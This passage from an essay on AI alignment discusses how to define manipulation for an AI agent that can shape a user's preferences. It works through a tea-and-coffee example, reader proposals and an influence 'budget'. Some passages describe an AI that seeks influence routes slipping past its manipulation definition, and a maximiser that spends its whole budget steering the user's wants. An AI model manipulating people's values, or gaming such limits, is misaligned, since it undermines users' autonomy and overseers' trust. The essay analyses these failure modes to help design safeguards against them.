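Max Harms, who had proposed the comparison with doing nothing as a stopgap, replied that it should apply only to a person's basic values. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plans, but it shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs to change how much he cares about them. Byrnes accepted that the original objection might be overstated, but still saw no way to give such an abstract motive to a brain-like AI, the kind Byrnes works on. Harms's distinction separates Ana's stale tea from her concern for the pickers. But it would also stop the agent from telling her how the pickers live if she would otherwise never find out, even though many people would want to know.

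Another reader described manipulation without mentioning free will, as one party spreading falsehoods or partial truths that predictably mislead another into acting in a way that serves the first. This covers Bob's lie but not an agent that changes someone's values with accurate information. A further suggestion was that the AI should try to get people to understand the evidence and arguments without trying to determine what they conclude. That is a good answer to the objection about bad explanations, since a teacher can care whether a pupil follows an argument without caring whether she accepts it. But the AI would still choose which arguments to explain, and in what order.

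Several readers thought clear cases were enough. They argued that people can consent to influence, as they do in therapy or coaching, and can ask an AI to report anything they might consider manipulative. A commenter replied that people who agree to therapy or coaching sometimes feel afterwards that they were manipulated. Another participant raised a more serious problem with reporting. An AI that strongly prefers some outcome could look for ways to influence the person that achieve it without matching anything the person would think to object to.

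One reader outlined an approach based on work at ARC, an AI alignment research group. The AI considers all the ways it could act and the future selves that would result, and acts only if those selves approve on the whole. This rules out an advertisement that wins over everyone who sees it, because the selves who never saw it would object. In another example, the AI could show someone a series of experiences that change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. If the experiences move her by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, equally often in either direction, her possible future positions are spread evenly around her present one, so the average doesn't change. If there is only one experience, and it moves her one unit towards cats, weighting the selves with and without it equally moves the average half a unit towards cats. The result depends on how the designer weights the possible selves,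 much as in Pettigrew's averaging. The reader expected the scheme to fail for very superintelligent systems if it relied only on future humans.

Byrnes's argument is strongest against an AI that searches hard for ways around its definition of manipulation. A definition with unclear borders can still be useful if the AI has no strong reason to approach those borders, or if people review what it does. Courts rely on a similarly rough distinction when they refuse to enforce an agreement someone signed while drunk.

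### The two-day verdicts

Suppose both drinks are in the house, and Ana, who wanted tea on day 1, asks for coffee on day 2. The table shows what the agent serves under three rules for each of the five causes. The last rule assumes that the agent can work out what she would have wanted without its influence.

| Cause of the request | Serve the latest request | Wait for her to confirm it the next morning | Serve what she would have wanted without the agent |
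|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of the tongue | Coffee | Tea | Tea |
| Midnight craving | Coffee | Tea | Coffee |
| Stale tea | Coffee | Coffee, a day late | Coffee, unless she learned it from the agent |
| Concern for the pickers | Coffee | Coffee, a day late | Coffee, unless the agent prompted it |
| A month of praise for coffee | Coffee | Coffee, a day late | Tea |

Combining the last two rules would deal with the slip, the craving and the praise. But if the agent told Ana that her tea was stale, it would have to keep serving it to her. To avoid this, the designer must let some of the agent's influence count, and so must distinguish telling Ana about the tea from praising coffee.

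Kanwal and Tran's budget makes it easier for an agent to entrench a want that is already likely than to create an unlikely one. Ana's wants can be measured by the probability that she will want coffee, which is 0.3 if the agent leaves her alone. Persuading her to want coffee moves this probability by 0.7, while persuading her to stay with tea moves it by only 0.3. A budget of 0.5 would therefore let the agent ensure that she wants tea, but not that she wants coffee.

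A maximiser will also use its whole budget. Suppose the agent judges each cup by what Ana wants when she drinks it, coffee isn't yet in the house, and the budget is 0.2. The agent's best plan is to buy coffee and persuade her to want it with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and otherwise leave her alone. This scores about 6.7, compared with 6.2 for the intended plan. In this example, the agent always leaves her alone only if the budget is zero.
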